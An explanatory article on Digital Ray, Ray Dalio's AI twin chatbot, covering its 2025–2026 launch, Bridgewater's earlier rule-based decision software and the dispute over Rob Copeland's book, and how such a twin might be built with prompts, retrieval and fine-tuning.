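# Digital Ray, Ray Dalio's AI twin

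## What is Digital Ray, and what was launched in April 2026?

Digital Ray is a chatbot that answers questions, by text or voice, as the American investor Ray Dalio might. Dalio introduced it on X on 20 April 2026 as his new AI twin. He said it was still in beta, meaning the public could try it while its developers kept changing it. Testers had been using a text version since around mid-2025, and a voice version followed that autumn.

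Dalio founded Bridgewater Associates in 1975, in a two-bedroom apartment in New York, and ran it for most of the next 50 years. It grew into the world's largest hedge fund (a private investment firm that trades on behalf of institutions and wealthy clients), according to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Ray Dalio*. Outside finance he is best known for *Principles: Life & Work* (2017), a book of rules for making decisions. The book came out of a habit he describes in *What I Have For You*, an undated page on his newsletter site. He recalls there that about 30 years ago he began to write down his goals and his ways of pursuing them, and he calls the resulting rules principles. He argues that nearly every situation is "another one of those", a type that has come up many times before, so someone who recognises the type can apply a rule that has already worked. He compares this to a baseball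 batter who learns to tell a curveball from a slider and has a practised response to each. If judgement does consist largely of such rules, a computer might hold a good part of it. Bridgewater had turned some of its rules into software long before chatbots became common.

Digital Ray is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by generating a likely next word or piece of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. ChatGPT works the same way. This basic procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so a language model sometimes makes up statements, called hallucinations, and presents them as confidently as true ones.

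An AI twin is software that converses as a particular real person would. It is now usually a language model with added material and instructions. Dalio called the product an "AI clone" in October 2025 and an "AI twin" in April 2026. Oninvest's *'Digital Ray'* reported in October 2025 how he distinguishes it from an ordinary chatbot. He reasoned that a general language model gives the general thinking on a question, and anyone who wants his own view has to ask him or the twin.

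An AI twin can therefore also be wrong by misreporting the person's views, even when its answer is sensible or correct. If Digital Ray advised a user to hold no gold, for example, some economists might defend the advice, but it would misrepresent Dalio. In October 2025, he recommended putting around 15% of a portfolio into gold (Shibu, 2025, *76-Year-Old Billionaire Ray Dalio Wants People to Ask Him Questions*).

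Financial News' *Ray Dalio plans AI version of landmark Principles coaching* described a plan for conversations without "hallucinations", and by October 2025 Dalio was telling the public that the bot "doesn't hallucinate", as quoted in the business magazine Fortune. He also cited ratings from people who had tried it and who, he said, found it hard to tell from the real Dalio. These ratings are weak evidence that the bot doesn't hallucinate, because they measure how convincing a conversation feels, and a hallucination can be entirely convincing.

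### The posts of April 2026

Most of the 20 April announcement is about Bridgewater. Dalio (2026) began by saying that many people see AI as a threat, but he has always seen it as a partner in making decisions. He cited a 2017 TED talk in which he showed a tool that embedded the firm's decision-making principles in algorithms. He wrote that the tool was meant to create an "idea meritocracy", a workplace where the best ideas win over bias, emotion and blind spots. He added that algorithmic decision-making "is coming at you fast" whether people like it or not, then introduced the product and described the earlier work as its foundation.

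Dalio said Digital Ray "isn't just a chatbot" but "a system trained on decades of principles and pattern recognition", designed to think as he does. He told readers to use it "to stress-test your own perspective for sharper, more confident choices."

Digital Ray is a chatbot, since a person types or speaks to it and receives a reply. Dalio presumably means that the replies come from his own material rather than from the internet at large. The system is designed to think as he does, but his post gave no test results to show that it does. He also did not explain whether Digital Ray uses code or data from the Bridgewater software or only takes its idea from it.

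A minute later Dalio (2026) added a link to a guest page at digitalray.ai and asked for feedback "to make it better". The most newsworthy change that day may have been easier access. Earlier testers had to sign up and wait, but the word "guest" in the address suggests that visitors could now try the twin without an invitation, though Dalio did not say so explicitly. The press still treated the post as the twin's first showing. IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's 'Digital Ray' AI Twin Thinks Like Him* reported that he had "unveiled" the beta, but also quoted his statements about it from the previous autumn.

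Ten days later, on 30 April, Dalio (2026) wrote that AI "isn't about replacing humans" but is a way to compound what people know and make it widely accessible. He said the twin let him turn his thinking into "a public resource, available beyond my own time limitations". It was still in beta, and he again invited people to use it and help improve it.

### How the product got there

Accounts differ on when the work began. According to Fortune, Dalio said he started in 2022 and described uploading decades of data that Bridgewater had first collected. Shibu, citing Business Insider, says the work began in 2024. Both dates could be right if Dalio first experimented with the material in 2022 and began building something for the public two years later, but neither reporter makes that distinction.

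The first version that outsiders are known to have tested was text-only. Markets Media's *Ray Dalio Launches “Digital Ray”* (2025) includes a statement dated 7 October 2025, in which Dalio said that this version had been in beta "for a few months now", which puts its start around the middle of the year. He was announcing an upgrade that added spoken conversation, and he invited volunteers who would use it actively and report back to sign up on principles.com, the website for his books and tools. ShareCafe's *Ray Dalio Launches AI ‘Digital Ray’* gives some support for the early October date by linking the launch to his speech at the Greenwich Economic Forum, an investment conference that Shibu also places in that month. However, Krasnova, in *Oninvest has been testing Ray Dalio's AI-clone for two weeks*, attributes a very similar statement to September, so Dalio may have begun promoting the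 twin some weeks earlier.

On 15 October Dalio asked his followers on X and LinkedIn to send questions about gold, saying he would use them and his answers "to educate my AI clone". Shibu found that the post on X drew more than 200 replies in its first hour, and Oninvest later counted almost 800 comments.

On 20 October 2025, Dalio wrote on X that he was releasing an AI clone of himself "to have unlimited conversations with everyone who cares to", and he called it version one. He said testers estimated that it was about 95% as good as talking to him about life and work, and about 80% as good on markets and politics. According to Fortune, he was the first of his Wall Street peers to offer the public this kind of advice service. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had already shown a digital twin of himself, but outsiders could not talk to it.

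After the October announcement, ordinary users had to join a waiting list. One group received invitations on Friday 21 November, according to Fortune (2025), whose reporter spent an hour with the bot. Krasnova, who had signed up after the September statement, did not get access until the end of January 2026. By the time of the April posts, Digital Ray had been in testing for most of a year, and journalists had published long accounts of questioning it.

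### What Dalio wants from it

The reason Dalio gives most often for Digital Ray is that he wants to talk with people he "previously didn't have the time to have exchanges with", as he put it in October 2025, when he was 76. He calls passing along what he has learned his main goal in life. On the newsletter page, he writes that he is in a transition stage, in which he plans to hand over his principles and tools through a few more books and animations, and that afterwards he will "be done and go quiet". A twin that can talk to anyone at any hour would continue the conversations after he stops.

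Dalio built the clone partly for himself. He wrote on X that building it is "both exciting and practical for me", and he expects a person to benefit from having their own clone as a "thought partner". In the 7 October statement, he also said he did it partly "because it's so cool".

In April, Dalio said the twin's purpose was to test one's own perspective, which is a somewhat different job from passing on his ideas. To pass them on, the twin needs fidelity, meaning that its answers are close to those Dalio would give. To test a user's plan, it needs to find the plan's flaws, which may depend on facts about the user's situation that Dalio never wrote about. A twin could do either job well and the other badly. Dalio treats them as one job, presumably because he believes his principles apply to most situations a person is likely to meet. On the newsletter page, though, he says that what matters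 most is "that you think for yourself in a principled way" and arrive at principles of your own.

### What a user can do with it

Users can type or speak to Digital Ray at any time, for as long as they like, and can save transcripts of spoken conversations in their chat history. Dalio suggests using the twin to explore an idea, make a decision or get through a difficult situation, and his newsletter page describes it as "AI-powered mentorship".

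Digital Ray's first subjects were life and work. In October 2025, Dalio said he was still training it on markets and investing and expected it to improve on those subjects. It will discuss the economy and investing in general terms, but it didn't name any specific stocks to buy or avoid when Fortune's reporter pressed it to.

Personalisation is optional. With the user's permission, the twin can "get to know them" and adapt its replies. It can also use their results from PrinciplesYou, a free personality test that takes about 40 minutes and that Dalio commissioned from the psychologists Adam Grant, Brian Little and John Golden. Dalio does not explain how the results alter the replies. They might change the advice itself or only its wording, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to learn what Dalio thinks.

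### Who operates it, and what has changed since

A user who describes a career crisis to the twin, with a personality profile attached, may want to know which company keeps the record, but neither Dalio's April 2026 posts nor the newsletter page names an operator. Dalio says "my AI team and I" developed the product. Nothing in the posts or on the page points to Bridgewater, which he no longer runs. Shibu's article links to a report that Dalio had sold his last shares in the firm.

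The best evidence points to PRIOS, LLC, a company in Westport, Connecticut, as a plausible operator of Digital Ray, but no document found so far confirms it. Sign-up for the voice beta ran through principles.com, and Principles' *Cookie Notice* (2024) gives PRIOS as the contact for that site. Principles' *Fraud Warning* lists PriOS LLC among the entities affiliated with Dalio, along with Principles LLC and the Dalio Family Office. PRIOS also provides PrinciplesUs, a subscription product with its own AI features, but PRIOS's *PrinciplesUs Service Terms* (2026) apply to that product and not to Digital Ray.

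AppGoblin's *DigitalRay*, a page of app statistics, lists an iPhone app of that name from VR OPCO LTD, first released in September 2024 and updated on 8 May 2026. The app's description promises direct access to Dalio's insights, and iPhoneAddict's *DigitalRay* lists it as free. If the app is official, some form of Digital Ray reached the public well before the 2025 betas. However, no source found connects VR OPCO with Dalio, and principles.com carries a fraud warning because strangers use his name, voice and likeness without permission. AppGoblin's estimate of roughly 20 active users a month covers only the app, not the website.

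A limited search of news up to early December 2026 found no announcement of a price for Digital Ray, a count of its users, a new feature or an end to the beta. Dalio has continued to promote the general idea. On 6 October 2026 he told a summit of family offices, which manage rich families' money, that investors should develop "their version" of AI to reflect their own values and choices. According to a press release reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Investment Advisers are Either Going to Be on the Crest of This* (2026), he described the future as "you and your AI partner" and urged investors to challenge what the AI tells them.

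## What had Dalio turned into software before?

Dalio's picture of an investor with an AI partner comes from how he says he worked at Bridgewater. He wrote down his reasons for a trade, turned them into instructions for a computer and compared its decisions with his own. He later tried to do the same for running the company. One of the resulting apps, the nearest forerunner of Digital Ray, let employees ask a question and find the principle that applied.

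### Investment rules

Dalio traces his interest in rules to the worst mistake of his career. In his 2017 TED talk, *How to Build a Company Where the Best Ideas Win*, he recalls working out that poorer countries could not repay their loans from American banks and predicting a debt crisis followed by an economic collapse. Mexico did default in August 1982, but the stock market and the economy then rose. He lost so much money that he let almost all his staff go and borrowed $4,000 from his father. According to The Hedge Fund Journal, the default marked the bottom of the market because the US Federal Reserve was starting to ease its policy. Dalio says the experience taught him to ask "How do I know I'm right?"

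Dalio wrote down the reasoning behind each trade, which let him check it. On principles.com, he describes watching himself make an investment decision, noting the criteria he used and turning them into algorithms, which are step-by-step instructions exact enough for a computer to follow. Columbia Business School calls his rules "if-then statements that govern investing decisions". *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together* gives a form that also includes a reason: "if this happens, do this because XYZ". A computer can carry out the rule without the reason, but people need the reason because it helps them notice when the world has changed and the rule may no longer work.

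Dalio's simplest example is a thermostat. A homeowner wants the heating on when the temperature falls below 68°F and off between midnight and 5 a.m., and one short formula can combine the two rules. In the passage from his book that appears in Meaning Ring's *Convert your principles into algorithms* (2019), the formula has the hours the wrong way round. Most readers will see what Dalio meant, but a computer following the formula would heat the house only between midnight and 5 a.m.

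An investment rule works the same way with different inputs. For example, a hypothetical rule, not one of Bridgewater's, could move 10% of the portfolio from cash into government bonds if unemployment has risen by at least half a percentage point in six months and inflation is below 3%. In those conditions the central bank will probably cut interest rates, which would make existing bonds worth more because they pay the older, higher rates.

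Suppose unemployment has risen from 4.1% to 4.8% in six months and inflation is 2.4%. The 0.7-point rise is above the program's 0.5-point threshold and inflation is below its 3% limit, so the program orders $10 million of bonds for a $100 million portfolio. If inflation were 3.1%, it would order nothing, however much unemployment had risen.

Before trusting the rule with money, an investor would backtest it on past data. A program might go through 50 years month by month, using only the figures that people had at the time, and record what an investor following the rule would have bought and earned. Suppose both conditions were met 20 times, and bonds beat cash over the following year in 14 of those cases. The investor would then study the six failures. If government borrowing had surged in four of them, the extra supply of bonds may have pushed prices down, and the rule might need a condition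 about borrowing. But with only 20 cases, an added condition can improve the past results by chance. To guard against this, Dalio tests each rule in many countries and as far back as he can, and insists on a reason for the rule that makes sense apart from the data.

The reporter Rob Copeland, who wrote *The Fund*, a critical book about Bridgewater, made one of the firm's trading rules public. In a New York Times article adapted from the book, *How Does the World's Largest Hedge Fund Really Make Its Money?* (2023), he writes that when interest rates fell in a country, Pure Alpha, the firm's main fund, would bet against that country's currency. Many other rules followed trends, on the theory that short-term moves in a market were likely to continue. Dalio spoke of hundreds of such signals. In 2015 he told the investor Bill Ackman on stage that Bridgewater had automated about 99% of its trading,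 and added, "They're my criteria, so I'm very comfortable."

Dalio compares the system to a car's GPS, which supplements the driver's sense of direction. He valued it most when people around him were frightened. He writes that he sometimes "felt like hugging our computers" during the weeks in autumn 2008 when the Dow Jones index fell 3,600 points.

### Rating people and weighting their votes

Dalio applied the same thinking to managing people. In the TED talk, he shows the Dot Collector, an app that Bridgewater's staff used to rate one another during meetings. It lists a few dozen qualities, and anyone can score a colleague's thinking on any of them from 1 to 10. His example is a research meeting held a week after the 2016 US election to discuss what a Trump presidency would mean for the economy. Jen, a 24-year-old researcher just out of college, gave Dalio a 3 for his balance of open-mindedness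 and assertiveness. Others scored him higher, and everyone could see all the scores and ask about the reasons for them.

Bridgewater's software combined each employee's scores from many meetings into a profile that the firm called a Baseball Card. Managers used these profiles to match people with jobs. For example, they might pair a creative but unreliable employee with someone reliable but less creative. They also used the profiles to decide how much each person's opinion should count in a vote.

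Dalio calls this believability. On principles.com, he writes that the most believable people on a subject have repeatedly succeeded at it and can explain the cause and effect behind their conclusions. The Dot Collector shows two results for each vote, one counting everyone equally and one giving more weight to believable people. In the talk, he showed a real vote in which the two results differed completely, but he did not go through the arithmetic.

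An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five people vote on whether to buy a country's bonds. Ana, Ben and Carla, who are new to the subject and have weights of 2, 2 and 3, vote yes. David and Elif, who have traded such bonds for years and have weights of 8 and 5, vote no. If every vote counts equally, yes wins by three to two. With weights, yes gets 7 of the 20 points (35%) and no gets 13 (65%), so the firm doesn't buy. David's 8 points alone outweigh the three yes votes, so the weighted result is only as reliable as the method used to set the weights.

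When the two results agreed, Bridgewater treated the matter as settled. When they differed, the group tried to resolve the disagreement. If that failed, it normally followed the weighted vote, although the person in charge could overrule that vote on some questions. Dalio writes that in 40 years he never made a decision against the weighted vote.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because Dalio's vote carried so much weight that he was unlikely to lose. In December 2016, Copeland and Bradley Hope reported in the Wall Street Journal that the software rated Dalio the most believable person at the firm on matters such as investing and leadership (reposted by Low (2016) as *How the World's Largest Hedge Fund Wants To Assure Its Future Greatness*). The dots are also colleagues' opinions, so a persuasive person, or one who can fire people, may collect high scores without having been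 right especially often.

### The Coach and PriOS

Dalio believes that nearly every situation is "another one of those", but a person still has to recognise which type it is. He compares this to identifying an animal's species and concedes that many cases are hybrids, in which several principles apply and a person has to weigh them against each other. He says he created an app called the Coach to help. *Principles app* (2019), a blog post on Bridgewater's in-house software, describes the Coach as a library of common situations linked to the relevant principles. According to Copeland and Hope, an employee entered a question and the app pointed to a passage in Dalio's rulebook, then 123 pages long.

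Jain (2025), in *Ray Dalio Reveals He Has Been Using AI For Decision Making*, reported a post on X in which Dalio recalled building the Coach so that colleagues could ask questions and draw on his way of making decisions. Dalio added that language models had made this process more seamless and useful. Digital Ray does for the public roughly what the Coach did for employees, though nothing published shows that the two share code.

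The Coach was an early piece of a much larger plan. The plan was formally named the Principles Operating System, or PriOS, and Dalio sometimes called it "The Book of the Future". According to Copeland and Hope, he wanted PriOS to search the staff for someone with the right talents for an open job. Two employees who disagreed would type in their opinions, and the software would rank them, consult the principles and recommend how to proceed. Eventually it would predict a meeting's outcome before it ended and guide employees through the day, down to whether to make a particular phone call.

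Dalio wanted PriOS to make nearly three-quarters of management decisions within five years. Many of the remaining staff would design the criteria for those decisions and step in when something went wrong. One employee described the project as "like trying to make Ray's brain into a computer". Dalio was 67, and part of the purpose was to let his way of running the firm survive him. *The World’s Biggest Hedge Fund is Embedding Its Founder’s Brain* (Morris, 2016) also calls succession a major motive.

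The Systematized Intelligence Lab, led by David Ferrucci, was at the centre of the work. Ferrucci had led the development of Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Copeland and Hope reported that his job was mostly to analyse the data Bridgewater gathered about its own employees, including the dots. Outsiders had expected him to look for hidden signals in financial markets. Copeland and Hope wrote that he joined in 2013, while Bridgewater gives his dates there as 2012 to 2021.

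The five years ended in late 2021, and no account found shows that PriOS came near its target. Parts of the project outlasted it. Dalio had the Dot Collector rebuilt for use outside Bridgewater, and the PriOS name remains in PRIOS, LLC, which may operate Digital Ray.

Bridgewater, meanwhile, turned to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules people wrote. Fortune (2024) reported on a new fund built on it. Greg Jensen, one of the firm's investment chiefs, called it "a leap" to use machine intelligence to generate alpha, or returns above the market's. Jensen had worked at Bridgewater since 1996, so his remark suggests that Pure Alpha had not worked that way.

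### Did Bridgewater really run on its rules?

Copeland argues that the firm's systems were largely for show. According to his article, Bridgewater presented itself as a place where staff debated ideas on their merits and people with good records gained influence, but only about ten people, the "Circle of Trust", knew how the firm traded. Every Monday hundreds of employees watched a long debate about the world economy that, he writes, had almost no bearing on the firm's investments. Dalio made the decisions, sometimes by phone from his yacht. "There was no grand system, no artificial intelligence of any substance," Copeland writes. He says the book draws on hundreds of interviews as well as emails, recordings and internal documents.

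Lawyers for Dalio and Bridgewater denied that Dalio made the decisions, saying that "the system makes the decision 98 percent of the time".

Both sides accept that the rules existed. Copeland himself writes that Dalio ran Pure Alpha largely through if-then rules and kept to them for decades, and that a new rule needed the approval of Dalio, Jensen and Bob Prince, the other investment chief. The two sides disagree about how often Dalio set the rules aside, and it would take the firm's trading records to find out. The 98% figure doesn't settle the question, because it is a share of the number of decisions, whatever their size. If Bridgewater made 1,000 trades and Dalio chose 20 of them, the system would have made 98% of the decisions, but those 20 trades could have carried half the money.

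Copeland also reports that senior investment staff once studied Dalio's individual trading ideas and found he had been wrong as often as right. In Copeland's account, Dalio crumpled the page and threw it away. The lawyers said that nobody commissioned such a study and no such meeting took place.

Much of *The Fund* is about management. Daniel (2023), in *Ray Dalio slams ‘tragedy’ of a New York Times journalist’s shocking book*, writes that it depicts a workplace where managers used the principles as weapons. In one episode, James Comey, who worked at Bridgewater before he led the FBI, investigates an employee for failing to bring in bagels as promised and holds several mock trials. Axios' *Crying staff, strippers, filthy poems* (2023) identifies the main question as whether the firm needed such harshness to earn its returns, and interprets the book as clearly showing that it did not.

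Dalio told a Fortune conference in November 2023 that Copeland's book was "fiction, created as fact". He said that Copeland bore a grudge because Bridgewater had once turned him down for a job, and that Copeland had invented conversations which both participants deny. He also said that a fact-checker had found more than 400 made-up points. Bridgewater called the book "ridiculous" and a "false and misleading portrayal of our company, culture, and community" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023). Copeland told Daniel that he stood by all of it and that neither Dalio nor the firm had raised any substantive criticism of its facts. Neither had indicated at that point that they would sue.

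Copeland's job application, which he disclosed in the book, gives him a possible motive but doesn't affect whether a given passage is true. A list of the 400 errors, with evidence, would be a much stronger reply than the number alone. Dalio also argued on LinkedIn that a firm like the one in the book could not have kept about a third of its staff for more than ten years. That is a fair point against the idea that everyone was miserable, but the 2016 report cites Bridgewater's own estimate that about a fifth of new hires left within a year, so the people who stayed may have been the ones the system suited.

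According to the 2016 report, Dalio responded to press leaks by restricting full access to the firm's high-level deliberations to about 10% of staff. When an employee asked in an open meeting whether this was proportionate, Dalio replied that, as the inventor of the management system, he had determined that it was. If the report is accurate, he settled the question by rank, which the idea meritocracy was supposed to prevent. A few months later he told the TED audience that Bridgewater recorded almost all conversations and "let everybody see everything". Copeland co-wrote the 2016 report, so it isn't independent support for his book.

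### Bridgewater's returns

Comparing Pure Alpha's results before and after Dalio left can't easily show whether its returns came from the rules or from his judgement, because he left in stages. Hedgeweek reports that he stepped down as chief executive in 2017 and formally gave up control in 2022, and Sen dates his withdrawal from investment decisions to 2020.

The fund did best in its early decades. Fortune (2009) put its average return at 15% a year before fees over the previous 18 years, and in the crash of 2008 it gained 9% while stocks fell 37%. But according to InvestmentNews' *Bridgewater soars 26% to lead pack of biggest hedge funds*, Pure Alpha II, a version of the fund, returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, and Dalio was still involved in investment decisions for most of that time.

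Pure Alpha's returns have varied widely since Dalio gave up control. The fund lost 7.6% after fees in 2023, according to Today in the Markets, and gained 11.3% in 2024, according to Reuters (2025). In 2025 Pure Alpha II returned 34%, which Bloomberg's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers of 2025* (2026) calls its best year ever. Institutional Investor reports the same figure but describes it as the flagship strategy's biggest gain since 2010.

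Too much else changed at the same time to conclude that the firm does better without its founder. Nir Bar Dea, who became sole chief executive in 2023, replaced staff and deliberately shrank Pure Alpha. Assets across the firm fell from about $150 billion to roughly $102 billion, according to Hedgeweek. A smaller fund can trade without pushing prices against itself, so the same rules might have earned more after Pure Alpha shrank.

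Markets also changed. InvestmentNews attributes the poor decade partly to very low interest rates, which reduced the price swings that such funds profit from. In 2025 conditions favoured the whole group. Sen cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the average fund of this type had gained about 15% by the end of November. Pure Alpha did far better, but either better rules or bolder judgement by the new managers could explain the gap.

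Bridgewater's early success is also consistent with both accounts. Copeland agrees with Dalio that the rules gave the firm an advantage in the late 1980s and 1990s, but he thinks the advantage faded once cheap computing let rivals write similar rules.

### From fixed rules to generated text

Dalio sharply distinguishes his old systems from programs that learn from patterns. In a passage of *Principles* reproduced in Meaning Ring's *Be Cautious about Trusting AI without Having Deep Understanding* (2019), he says that Bridgewater used "expert systems", in which designers set the criteria based on their understanding of cause and effect. He contrasts these with "mimicking", in which a computer copies patterns without understanding the logic behind them, and "data mining", the search for patterns in huge amounts of data. He says both can be extremely useful where the future resembles the past,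 but he would find it intolerable to be unable to argue the logic behind his own decisions.

A language model is much closer to the programs he was wary of, since nobody writes out the criteria it uses to choose its next word. His warning was mainly about investing, where a pattern stops being profitable once enough people trade on it. A chatbot that discusses careers doesn't have that problem, but it does have the other weakness he describes, since users can't inspect the logic behind its answers.

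With unemployment up 0.7 points, an old-style program following the invented bond rule always buys bonds when inflation is 2.4% and never when it is 3.1%. Anyone can find the condition that decided the result, change it and run the test again. An AI twin given the same question writes the sort of paragraph Dalio might write about bonds. It may apply the rule correctly or leave out the inflation condition, and rewording the question may change the advice. The twin can give a reason, but that is generated text too, and it may not describe what led to the recommendation. Backtesting is also harder, since a language model may have learned from its training text how past markets turned out.

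Developers can combine the two methods by having a language model pass the numbers to a fixed program and report the result. Dalio has not said whether Digital Ray does this.

The Coach directed employees to passages Dalio had written, though it could choose the wrong one. Digital Ray composes its own wording, even on questions he never wrote about, so it can misreport his views.

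## How is it built, and what has not been disclosed?

How much of Digital Ray's wording comes from Dalio depends on what material its developers used and how they pass it to the language model. Dalio has talked fairly freely about the material but has not named the model or the developers. Web searches found no technical account of the system, so the clues to its design are Dalio's remarks, early users' experience and a job advertisement from his family office.

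### The material

Digital Ray is built mainly on the principles and decision-making criteria that Dalio has written down. He says he has recorded nearly all of them over 35 years. Oninvest reports that his team trained the twin on 40 years of such texts and on his answers to people's questions. IBTimes UK also lists his books and interviews, and Fortune lists his public speeches.

Written principles are good material for a chatbot because they usually include reasons. In his newsletter essay on AI, Dalio says that principled thinking starts by describing cause and effect, then sets out what a person should do about it. A model can apply such a rule to a new case more easily than it can learn from decisions recorded without reasons. But in the same essay he allows for "discretionary overrides" where a criterion can't be made systematic. Books of principles probably record few of these, so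 a twin that learned mainly from the books may follow Dalio's rules more strictly than he does.

Dalio uploaded Bridgewater data, according to Fortune (2025), but he has not said what kind. It could be market statistics, employees' ratings of one another or recordings of meetings. Recordings would be the most useful for imitating him, since they would show how he argues when someone disagrees. They would also contain the words of colleagues who may never have agreed to help train a public chatbot.

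For recent events, the twin relies on an algorithm that scrapes (automatically collects) "news articles, social media posts, and interviews given by Dalio", according to Fortune. This could mean that the algorithm collects news in general or only what Dalio himself says and writes. Fortune seems to mean his own output, because it warns that the twin would have no current material after his death. But Krasnova found that the twin could produce information about Kevin Warsh soon after President Trump had named him as a candidate to lead the Federal Reserve. Either Dalio had already commented on Warsh or the twin had another source of news.

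The difference affects how a user should take an answer about this week's events. The twin can report Dalio's view if he has discussed the event, but if it has only a news story, it has to guess what he would think, and the answer will probably sound much the same. The scraper also has to keep out articles that quote Digital Ray, or the twin's guesses could be fed back to it as Dalio's own statements.

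In October 2025, Dalio asked for questions about gold to help fill gaps in this material. In Shibu's examples, one person asked which form of gold is best to buy and on which platform, and another asked whether a gold-backed fund was safe. Dalio had not answered anyone when Shibu's article appeared later that day, and it is unclear how many answers he eventually wrote. Answers to such questions would be valuable because books on decision-making rarely cover them. But his answers may not have changed the twin's behaviour much, since it told Krasnova a few months later that it declined to comment on specific investment products.

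Ivan Salin, an early user who is a country head of health and safety at the brewer AB InBev, wrote on LinkedIn that Digital Ray "actually communicates in Ray's voice". A common design uses one program to turn the user's speech into text, a language model to write a reply and another program to read it aloud in an imitation of the person's voice. Some newer models handle sound directly. Dalio has not said which design he uses. With separate programs, if the first transcribes "fifty per cent in gold" as "fifteen", the language model receives the wrong question, and the saved transcript may be the only place where the user can spot the mistake.

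### Checking the answers

In a LinkedIn post quoted by IBTimes UK, Dalio says he checks the twin's answers by hand "to see if it's what I would actually say", with help from others because the work takes so much effort. This is the most reassuring thing he has disclosed about the twin, because only he can say with authority what he would have said.

But he can check only a small share of the conversations. If he spent an hour a day on this, at two minutes per answer, he would check about 11,000 answers a year. Krasnova alone asked more than 70 questions about investment portfolios, and a thousand users who each asked that many would get more than 70,000 answers on that subject.

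The benefit of each check depends on what happens after Dalio rejects an answer. His team could add a corrected answer to the twin's documents, rewrite its instructions, or use the correction to train the model further. A correction about gold might improve later answers about gold but not those about silver. Dalio has not said what happens after he rejects an answer or how often he does so.

A person who reads a fluent answer in his own style may accept it even if he would have answered differently before seeing it. Dalio could avoid this by writing his own answer first and then comparing the two, but he describes only reading the twin's answers.

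Users are another source of corrections, and Dalio (2026) has asked them to help improve the twin. They can report that an answer was confusing or useless, but few can tell whether it misrepresents Dalio. He has not said whether his team trains the model on their conversations.

### One question, three methods

Developers usually build an AI twin from an existing language model by giving it standing instructions, looking up relevant documents for each question, training it further on examples, or combining these methods. The question "Should I hold more gold?" shows how the methods differ.

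The standing instructions are called a system prompt. The model receives them before the user's first message, and the user normally doesn't see them. For a Dalio twin, they might include instructions to answer in the first person as Ray Dalio, to explain the cause and effect behind each view and to avoid recommending particular securities. The model's only other input is the question about gold. All its information about Dalio comes from its original training, which probably included a good deal because so much has been published by and about him.

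A twin of this kind is cheap and can be ready in an afternoon. It will probably say that gold diversifies a portfolio and protects against the falling value of money, which is a fair summary of Dalio's general view. But it may get the details wrong. The model may have finished its original training before October 2025, when Dalio recommended holding about 15% in gold, so it may give an older figure or make one up. It may also repeat what financial advisers generally say about gold, in Dalio's style. A developer can put much more text into the prompt, and many recent models can take a whole book, but the model has to process all of it for every question and may miss the relevant sentence.

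Retrieval deals with this by choosing a few passages for each question. The developer first divides Dalio's books, posts and interviews into short passages. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks about gold, the program converts the question the same way and looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's list.

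Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question becomes (0.6, 0.8), a passage about gold in portfolios is (0.8, 0.6), and a passage about firing managers is (1, 0). The program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The gold passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the passage about firing managers 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The program picks the gold passage and gives it to the model with the question.

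The passage might be what Dalio said at the Greenwich Economic Forum, which Shibu quotes. Looking at gold "just from a strategic asset allocation perspective", he said, a person would probably hold something like 15%, because gold does very well when the typical parts of a portfolio go down. This gives the model the right figure and the reason for it, but not the amount of gold the user owns. Someone with $10,000 of gold in a $200,000 portfolio holds 5% and would need another $20,000 to reach 15%. The twin should tell someone who already holds 25% that Dalio's figure is lower. A good twin would ask about the user's holdings before answering, rather than telling both people to buy because the passage favours gold.

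The program can also choose the wrong passage. The score measures how similar the subjects are, so a remark about gold from ten years ago may score as high as one from last month. Developers can date the passages and favour recent ones, but then the program may miss an old explanation that Dalio still stands by. His remark was also about long-term allocation, and a model that leaves this out may turn it into advice about what to buy this week.

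Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer collects questions with the answers Dalio gave, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those answers more likely. For example, Dalio told the forum that gold is "a very excellent diversifier". Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives "diversifier" a 2% probability after the words "a very excellent". The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 3.9 here. It then changes the internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for every word in every example. If the probability rises to 40%, the penalty falls to about 0.9.

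When a user later asks about gold, the fine-tuned model may receive only the question. It then answers from patterns it learned in training, including tone and typical lines of reasoning, which are hard to describe in an instruction. Fine-tuning is less reliable for facts. If Dalio lowers his recommendation from 15% to 10%, the model will keep giving the old figure until someone retrains it. If it was trained on too few examples, it may also apply a figure to the wrong subject and recommend 15% in silver. It can't cite the document behind an answer because it isn't given any documents when it answers.

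A public dataset of imagined conversations about management shows what such examples can look like. Each example opens with a one-sentence description of Dalio giving advice on managing people, followed by the conversation up to his next reply. The model learns to produce that reply. A conversation with four replies from Dalio therefore yields four examples, each longer than the last. In one, a manager reports that a trainee is doing "ok, but kind of underperforming", and the imagined Dalio asks whether the cause is a lack of ability or a lack of learning. Nothing links this dataset to Digital Ray. The dataset's replies are mostly one blunt line, while the twin gives journalists several careful paragraphs.

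### Can instructions capture a person's judgement?

The choice between these methods depends partly on how much of his judgement Dalio has written down. If he has written down nearly all of it, as he says, then good instructions and a good search of his documents should reproduce much of it. If much of it is intuition he never put into words, the developers need examples of him using it.

Research at Bridgewater, his old firm, supports using examples, at least for one kind of work. The firm tried to get language models to reproduce its experts' judgement on six financial tasks. Even with the best prompts its researchers could write, leading models stayed below 80% accuracy, the level the firm says investors expect from a system they could trust in daily work. Software that rewrites prompts automatically did not raise accuracy further. Bridgewater's explanation is that experts can't put all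 of their intuition into a prompt, and that the judgements they find hardest to explain are often the most important.

According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, fine-tuned a model that reached 84.7% accuracy on six document-filtering tasks. The best off-the-shelf model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%, so the fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors.

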